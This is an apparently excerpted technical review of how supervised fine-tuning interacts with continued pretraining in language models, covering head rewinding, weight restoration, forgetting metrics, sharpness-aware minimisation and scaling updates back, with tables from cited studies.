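The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which process the text in parallel. To rewind a head, Borodin and colleagues reset its four blocks of weights to their values from before CPT and left the rest of the model unchanged. This completely reverses the CPT update within that head (*a* = −1).

The order of rewinding matters, because some heads are more important to the new domain than others. In the larger models, the most successful ranking used the sizes of two CPT updates:

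score = scaled size of the head's change in maths CPT − scaled size of its change in text CPT

The researchers scaled the sizes of the changes in each run to a range from 0 to 1. A head with a low score changed little in maths CPT, or changed about as much when the model trained on ordinary text, so its change probably wasn't specific to maths. They rewound those heads first.

In the 7-billion-weight model, rewinding up to 60% of the attention heads caused no clear loss on GSM8K, and rewinding about 15% improved accuracy by up to 4%. In the released 32-billion-weight model, rewinding every head still gave an improvement. The MLP layers kept their CPT updates throughout, so the maths gains in that model must have come largely from outside the attention heads.

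If SFT had made the same changes to the 7-billion-weight model, measurements of its weights would have shown complete reversal in most heads, but the model would have done just as well on GSM8K.

Attention holds about a third of the weights in each layer of the 7-billion-weight model, so 60% of the heads account for about a fifth of the layer weights. The 4% gain is the best result among many proportions of heads tested, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate a gain. GSM8K also measures only one of the things that maths CPT might have taught.

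The amount of original pretraining made a large difference. In Borodin and colleagues' small model, pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, rewinding heads quickly damaged maths performance. In models pretrained on trillions of tokens, CPT changed some heads much more than others, and many of the changes were dispensable.

#### The weaker directions

Borodin and colleagues also split the CPT update to each matrix into its singular directions, deleted the weakest ones, and added the rest to the weights from before CPT. For attention matrices, they did this separately for each head.

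| Model | Directions removed | Effect on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 30% | About a tenth of its accuracy lost |
| 7 billion weights | 50% | No measurable loss |
| 13 billion weights | 70% | No measurable loss |

Removing the weaker half of an update's directions removes much less than half of the update. In a square matrix of random numbers, the weaker half accounts for only about 11% of the squared length, so removing it would be equivalent to a second update with an *a* of −0.11. The share is larger in long, narrow matrices, such as those of single heads, and usually smaller when training has concentrated the update in a few strong directions.

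This redundancy makes it harder to tell from the weights whether SFT has preserved what the model learned in CPT. SFT could reverse many weak parts of a CPT update without affecting the model's maths ability, while a smaller change to a few strong parts might seriously harm it. The models' tolerance also had limits, and Borodin and colleagues think CPT updates don't compress well enough for merging methods that randomly discard most of an update.

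Borodin and colleagues also disagree with Song and Utiyama about combining separate CPT updates. They found that averaging models trained on two domains worked worse than training one model on both, while Song and Utiyama's OptiMer produced merged models that outperformed training on mixed data. The difference may arise because Song and Utiyama tuned the merge weights using questions from relevant benchmarks, but their mixed-data baseline used equal amounts of each dataset and a fixed instruction weight.

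### Restoring weights changed by SFT

The same approach can test whether SFT damages earlier knowledge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer factual questions, such as where a person was born, without looking anything up. Before fine-tuning, they had each base model complete sentences stating the facts, and grouped the facts by how often the model got them right. They then ran SFT on facts from one group at a time.

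Training Llama 3 8B on more questions often made it worse. Its average accuracy on test questions was 55.33% after SFT on 240 facts that the base model had never completed correctly, and 44.96% after SFT on 1,920 such facts. Training on unfamiliar facts also made the model worse at recalling familiar ones. On the facts the base model knew best, accuracy was 83.46% after SFT on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, compared with 93.19% after SFT on the same number of well-known ones.

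The models' predictions changed in a similar way. Ye and colleagues compared the probabilities for the first word of each answer before and after SFT. Beyond a few hundred training examples, the difference grew with more data, especially when the facts were unfamiliar, and accuracy fell as the difference grew. This is only a correlation, so they tested the effect of the weight changes directly.

They ranked every weight by its relative change,

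r = |value after SFT − value before SFT| / |value before SFT|

and reset the weights with the largest r to their values from before SFT. The table shows average accuracy for three models, each trained on 1,920 facts. The column headings give the share of completions that the base model had got right for the training facts.

| Weights restored | None right | Over 25%, up to 50% right | Over 75% right |
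|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96 | 58.80 | 55.22 |
| 5% | 49.85 | 61.10 | 57.34 |
| 20% | 54.81 | 62.21 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 55.44 | 59.97 | 56.50 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 1.62 | 0.60 |

Restoring 20% of the weights to their values before SFT improved all three models and nearly eliminated the extra damage from using 1,920 unfamiliar facts instead of 240. This is good evidence that changes to those weights caused some of the harm, because the edit involved no new training. It is less clear that the SFT model still stored the facts, because some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the restored weights.

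Restoring more weights eventually destroyed performance. Two models trained on other groups of facts dropped to 22.06% and 6.92% when 40% of their weights were restored, and every model failed at 60%. The edit probably removed the changes that made the models answer questions in the expected form. They are unlikely to have lost all their factual knowledge, because at 60% most of their weights were the original ones.

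#### The meaning of "90% of updates"

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of SFT updates don't contribute to knowledge. The 90% is a share of the sum of all the relative changes in the weights, not of the number of weights or the distance they moved. The researchers reached that share by restoring about 20% of the weights to their values before SFT.

Relative change tends to be larger for weights that started close to zero. A weight that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has a relative change of 10, while one that moves from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of only 0.1, although it moved ten times as far. A few weights that started near zero can therefore make up most of the total relative change, and in these models the top 1% accounted for about 70% of it. So the result doesn't show that most of an SFT increment's length is unnecessary.

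The restored weights weren't concentrated in any particular kind of matrix either. About 81% were in MLP matrices, which also contain about 81% of the weights in each Llama 3 8B layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that MLP matrices are a good target for improving fine-tuning, but an even spread of restored weights would give the same result.

Restoring whole layers gave a clearer pattern. For most of the models trained on 240 facts, undoing SFT in the bottom four layers sharply reduced accuracy. In one, it dropped from 59.12% to 2.80%. Undoing SFT in any block of four layers from the ninth to the twenty-eighth changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. SFT had changed those middle layers too, but the model could do this task about as well without the changes in any single block.

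#### How much earlier knowledge SFT damaged

The restoration results are evidence that SFT can damage a model's recall of knowledge it already had, and that the amount of damage depends on the data. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts reduced accuracy on other known facts. But the damage didn't appear on every task. When Ye and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on summarising news, restoring up to 10% of the weights made almost no difference, and restoring more lowered the scores. On GSM8K, however, restoring 10% raised accuracy from 57.69% to 59.60%.

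These experiments had no CPT stage, so the earlier knowledge came from the original pretraining. Knowledge from a short CPT run might be more fragile because the model has trained on it less. But it might be safer if the SFT data covers the same language or field, because the model would keep training on it.

### Editing a model after both stages

Similar edits could test sequential training more directly. Anyone with the base, CPT and SFT checkpoints could subtract the CPT increment from the final model:

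W₂ − d₁ = W₀ + d₂

Subtracting the CPT update from the final model leaves the base model plus the SFT update, which was learned after CPT. If this model followed instructions as well as the final model, the SFT update wouldn't depend on the CPT update for that ability. If it followed them less well, the SFT update might depend on the CPT update, or it might be poorly matched to the base weights.

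Running the same SFT on the base model would help separate those explanations. Developers could add the weight change from that run to the CPT model, then compare the result with the model that went through CPT and then SFT. Unlike the chat vector comparison, this would use the same instruction data and training method for both models. If the sequentially trained model did better, SFT must have adapted to the changes from CPT, though not necessarily by extending them.

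A third edit would test the extension itself. In each matrix, *a*·d₁ is the part of the SFT increment that reinforces or reverses the CPT update, so removing it leaves

W₂ − a·d₁ = W₁ + r

If *a* were positive and the edit made the model worse at Tibetan, the reinforcement would have been useful, whereas if *a* were negative and the edit made the model better, the reversal would have been harmful. The norm table suggests that *a* is only about 0.005 in a typical matrix of the Tibetan model, so the edit would probably have little effect outside the embeddings.

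## Tests of what models still know and can do

Editing the weights can show which parts of an update a model depends on. Developers also have to test the model's abilities at several checkpoints to find out whether supervised fine-tuning preserved what the model learned during continued pretraining.

| What to test | Checkpoints to compare | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The language or field of the CPT text | After CPT and after SFT | Whether SFT damaged what CPT added |
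| The base model's older abilities | Base, after CPT and after SFT | Which stage damaged them, if either did |
| Any ability whose score fell | The final model, before and after brief retraining that can't reveal the answers | Whether the ability survived but had become hard to use |

The third row is the recovery test from the biography experiment. Studies of real models rarely include all three tests, and the small Tibetan study tested only Tibetan.

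### How averages hide losses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* defines forgetting as the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. The paper counts the two separately because they can cancel out in the average score. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after SFT may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others.

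On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. With k options, a guessing model is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so the number of lucky guesses is about the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies before and after training, the paper estimates the forgetting due to chance as

(1 − A₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − A₂)

and subtracts it. With four options, the model above would have 3% chance forgetting, leaving 12%.

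This correction is probably too small, because a model that guesses at a question before SFT will often guess again afterwards. Suppose the model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40. It gets about 10 of those right by luck, and if it guessed again it would miss about 7.5 of those 10. An unchanged model would therefore seem to forget 7.5%, and the formula would remove only 3 points of that.

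Two checks suggest the error is smaller in practice. A stricter measure, based on questions where repeated runs agreed, gave similar results. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights whose extra training barely changed its scores, forgetting was only 1.3% after correction.

### Forgetting in widely used models

The paper compares models before and after a training stage, in nearly 30 pairs. The closest match to SFT after CPT is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which went through CPT on code and then instruction tuning. The general Qwen2.5 models, which had instruction tuning without the code stage, are the comparison. The figures below are percentages, corrected for guessing.

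| Stage | Size (billion weights) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT on code | 3 | 50.9 | 48.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| | 7 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | 14 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| | 32 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Instruction tuning after code CPT | 3 | 48.2 | 40.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| | 7 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| | 14 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
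| | 32 | 72.2 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Instruction tuning without code CPT | 3 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| | 7 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | 14 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| | 32 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Instruction tuning lowered the 14-billion-weight coding model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, yet 8.9% of all questions went from right to wrong. At every size, instruction tuning caused more forgetting in the coding models than in the general models. CPT may have made the coding models' older abilities easier to lose, or Alibaba may have tuned these models on a narrower set of instructions.

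The paper classes forgetting below 10% as low and between 10% and 20% as moderate. These percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model couldn't answer to begin with. The smallest coding model lost the ability to answer more than a quarter of the questions it could answer before instruction tuning.

None of the benchmarks involves writing a program, so the results show what happened to the coding models' older abilities, but not whether instruction tuning preserved the coding skill that continued pretraining had added.

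Some of the measured forgetting may also be a change in how models present their answers. The prompts for base models included worked examples, while those for tuned models gave written instructions. Coding models that had not yet been instruction-tuned seemed to forget much more when the researchers tested them without worked examples, largely because they embedded their answers in code.

Even so, the paper found much less forgetting than most earlier research on continual learning, in which models learn tasks one after another. It rates one earlier study's loss of about 10 points on MMLU as high. The difference is larger than it appears, because that loss is net of answers that went from wrong to right, and counting only those that went from right to wrong would normally give a higher figure.

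The training data probably explains much of the difference. Continual-learning experiments often use a series of narrow tasks, while developers of released models tend to train on broad mixtures. Developers also presumably don't release checkpoints that have forgotten too much.

The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly among the models for which the paper measures it. The first three models in the table have seven billion weights each, and s1.1 comes in three sizes.

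| Model | Size of weight change, relative to the weights | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (CPT on code) | 87% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3 (reasoning training) | About 20% | 8.4% |
| OpenThinker (reasoning training) | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| s1.1 (brief reasoning training) | 0.6% | 3.9% to 7.7%, depending on size |

OpenThinker forgot the most, although its weights changed far less than those of OpenThinker3 or Qwen2.5-Coder. These models are too few, and their training data too different, to establish a trend, but they show that a small update can do more damage than a large one.

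### The larger Tibetan project

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Curated Data to Scalable Models*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B to Tibetan with far more data than Chen and colleagues used. The first CPT stage used about 15 billion tokens of Chinese, 15 billion of English and 8.5 billion of Tibetan. A second stage added 4.56 billion tokens of long documents in the same languages. SFT then used 1.45 million examples, 36% of them in Tibetan.

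The table shows the model's scores on Tibetan tests after each stage. The first four tests are multiple-choice, TibetanQA measures reading comprehension, and the last two rows are BLEU scores for translation.

| Test | Score from guessing | Base | After first CPT stage | After second CPT stage | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 26.69 | 30.30 | 30.09 | 30.64 |
| ARC | About 25 | 29.60 | 44.32 | 44.62 | 48.39 |
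| XCOPA | 50 | 51.80 | 59.80 | 58.60 | 57.80 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 49.97 | 60.80 | 60.60 | 61.86 |
| TibetanQA (F1) | – | 32.38 | 66.15 | 55.52 | 63.15 |
| Chinese to Tibetan | – | – | 13.81 | 20.86 | 21.56 |
| English to Tibetan | – | – | 9.20 | 13.56 | 11.42 |

SFT raised five of the seven scores and lowered two, so on average the model kept its Tibetan well. These scores are better evidence than the small study's perplexities because they cover several skills. But Yang and colleagues report only averages, so it's unknown how many questions the model got right before SFT and wrong after.

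The largest loss came from the second CPT stage, which cut the TibetanQA score by almost 11 points. SFT then added back more than 7 points, about 70% of the loss. Without the checkpoint between these two stages, only the net drop of 3 points would have been visible, and SFT would have seemed to cause it.

Yang and colleagues report no comparable stage-by-stage test of the model's older abilities in Chinese and English. Their only English test outside translation measured whether the model could find a sentence hidden in a long document. They included Chinese and English text partly to prevent forgetting, but their results can't show how well this worked.

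### Varying the training budgets

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch and varied the amount of training at each stage. Their main series used a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text. They then applied CPT on mathematical text, followed by SFT on 100,000 maths questions. In some runs they also replayed original pretraining text during CPT. The table shows scores on a corrected version of the GSM8K school maths problems after the same SFT.

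| Maths text in CPT (billion tokens) | Replayed text (billion tokens) | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.04% |
| 50 | 0 | 19.27% |
| 48.4 | 1.6 | 16.21% |
| 42 | 8 | 21.01% |
| 34 | 16 | 15.22% |

After the same SFT, models that had been through CPT scored at least two and a half times as high as those that hadn't, so SFT built on CPT in terms of behaviour. But the models' scores on these problems before SFT aren't available, so the experiment can't show how much of the maths learned in CPT survived SFT.

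Replay during CPT protected the model's general abilities. Without it, scores on general language tests fell gradually as CPT continued, while with eight billion replayed tokens they stayed higher throughout. Qi and colleagues recommend replaying about 5% of the original pretraining text, or eight billion tokens, which is 16% of the CPT mixture. The evidence for an ideal amount is weak because the scores rise and fall irregularly as the amount changes. The lead of 1.74 points over no replay, measured on 1,319 test problems, could also be due to chance.

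When SFT repeated the same 100,000 questions, scores on logic, code reasoning, tables and common sense peaked after two to four passes and then declined, while maths scores kept rising until about eight passes. Using more SFT questions, with a single pass through each set, kept improving maths but sometimes lowered the other scores.

Perplexity on held-out text had almost no correlation with task accuracy across their post-trained models. This is another reason to be cautious about the small Tibetan study, whose main evidence of retention was a fall in perplexity.

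### Good retention without shared directions

Even if a model passed every retention test, its SFT update might not have built on the CPT update. The standard approximation for the change in an old loss shows why. Near a minimum, only its curvature term matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) write that term as

½‖d₂‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of d₂. Halving the length of the update cuts the damage to a quarter, and halving the curvature cuts it in half. The formula doesn't contain the CPT update, d₁, so a model can retain what CPT taught if the SFT update is short or if the loss is flat in that direction.

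#### A small learning rate and a short update

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates. They compared checkpoints that had reached the same SFT training loss. Fine-tuning always lowered the average score on six tests of general ability, and higher learning rates lowered it more.

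Higher learning rates also changed the models' internal states more at any given SFT loss. The researchers gave the base and fine-tuned models the same text and computed the principal angles between the main directions of their internal activity, where larger angles mean more change.

They explain this by looking at a single training step. Doubling the step's size roughly doubles the rotation of the internal states, but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. Suppose a small step improves the loss by 1 unit and rotates the states by 1°, while a step twice as large improves it by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2°. Reaching the same loss with the larger steps would then cause 25% more rotation.

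Rofin and colleagues matched the runs by training loss, not by how far the weights moved, so the runs with higher learning rates may have moved them farther. They also didn't measure how well each model performed the new task on unseen examples. The experiment still shows that developers can change how much a model forgets without changing the SFT data.

Short training also limits forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*, five models that had brief reasoning training on small datasets forgot 2.6% to 7.7%. Both Tibetan projects used a learning rate for SFT that was a fifth of the rate at the start of CPT, so good retention of Tibetan would be unsurprising whatever the directions of the two updates.

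#### Old material in the SFT data

A model can also keep an ability because training continues to exercise it, as in the biography experiment when the researchers replayed old questions. Replay does not require the old and new updates to align, because the training loss penalises mistakes on the old material.

Released models show a similar pattern. Three reasoning models, each with seven billion weights, started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model. The one trained mainly on code forgot 17.7%, while two from the OpenThinker series, trained on broader mixtures, forgot 12.6% and 8.4%. The amount of data and other settings also differed, so differences in the mixture may not explain the whole gap.

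Yang and colleagues' SFT data contained 520,000 Tibetan examples. Their good Tibetan results could come from this practice alone.

#### A flat loss around the starting weights

Watts and colleagues tested the curvature explanation by pretraining the base model with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low.

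The main comparison used 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens with either SAM or the usual AdamW. The researchers fine-tuned both on code at many learning rates and compared runs that had learned the code equally well. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, or 80% less. SAM had a similar advantage among base models with the same pretraining loss, so its slower training doesn't fully explain the difference.

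A larger experiment resembles CPT followed by SFT. It started from a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model already trained on four trillion tokens and continued pretraining for another 50 billion, using either SAM or the standard recipe. After the same kind of maths SFT, the SAM version had lost 31% less performance on general benchmarks than the standard version.

SAM also reduced the damage by 40% when Watts and colleagues compressed the weights to four bits each. Compression rounds the weights without training the model, so it doesn't build on earlier learning. SAM's benefit here is strong evidence that a model can keep its abilities simply because it tolerates small changes to its weights.

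The learning rate during pretraining also affects this tolerance. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run. Rofin and colleagues studied SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, and found that its sensitivity to random changes stayed level until the rate started to fall, then rose sharply. Fine-tuning from checkpoints saved after that point caused more forgetting.

That timing alone doesn't prove a cause, but Watts and colleagues varied the length of the final decline. Retention was best when the decline took up 5% of training, the shortest they tried, while a 20% decline gave the best base model. A CPT run with a long final decline might leave new knowledge easier for SFT to damage, though neither team tested this in a new language.

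### When the final checkpoint goes too far

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured what models learned from SFT and what they lost. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 maths examples or 23,000 medical ones. Their general score averages results on tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning.

Researchers compared full fine-tuning with methods that train far fewer parameters. LoRA adds small trainable matrices. KeepLoRA is a variant of LoRA that keeps its updates away from the strongest directions of the original weights. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) applies trainable rotations to the weight matrices.

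| Method | Maths score | General score after maths SFT | Medical score | General score after medical SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 35.30 | 46.97 | 46.36 | 46.97 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.63 | 34.22 | 53.63 | 34.41 |
| LoRA | 42.47 | 39.22 | 47.91 | 36.06 |
| KeepLoRA | 40.53 | 43.75 | 45.60 | 47.09 |
| OFT | 46.93 | 44.37 | 48.63 | 42.40 |
| OFT, scaled back to 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 | 48.83 | 48.15 |

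Models learned the most with full fine-tuning but lost more than 12 points of general ability. KeepLoRA preserved more than ordinary LoRA but learned less, as expected from a method that keeps updates out of important directions. Some of the general losses may not be lost knowledge, because the general tests allowed only 1,024 tokens of context and a model that had learned to write out long reasoning might have reached that limit.

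The last row comes from scaling the update back after training. For full fine-tuning and LoRA, the scaled weights are

W(α) = W₀ + α(W* − W₀)

where W₀ is the model before SFT, W* is the final checkpoint and α runs from 0 to 1. For OFT, the researchers reduced the strength of the rotations instead. They found that the final checkpoint had often passed the best balance between the new skill and the old ones. Scaling back recovered general ability while keeping much of the improvement on the new task, and simply stopping SFT earlier didn't give the same balance.

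With OFT, scaling back to 0.4 brought the general scores slightly above their starting values without lowering the maths or medical scores. Choosing the best of several settings can exaggerate such gains. But Huang and colleagues also tried a rule that set the strength of each layer's rotation from the layer that had changed least, without a search. The results were nearly as good, at 47.83 on maths and 46.86 on the general tests.

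All updates along the straight-line path have the same direction and differ only in length. If the starting model had been through CPT, every scaled version of the SFT update would have the same cosine similarity and subspace overlap with the CPT update, even though the models would differ in how much they retained.

Scaling back the weight changes from fine-tuning doesn't always work. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found that mixing OpenThinker3's weights with those of its starting model produced a model that repeated itself endlessly. The same method slightly improved OpenThinker, whose weights had changed much less, so mixing may be safer after a small update.

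The paper also reports poor results from mixing Qwen2.5-Coder with the Qwen2.5 base model. But in seven of the nine categories, the reference accuracies in the tables of these results exactly match those of the coding model before and after instruction tuning. If the tables actually describe a mixture of those two versions of the coding model, the experiment scaled back instruction tuning after CPT, with little benefit.
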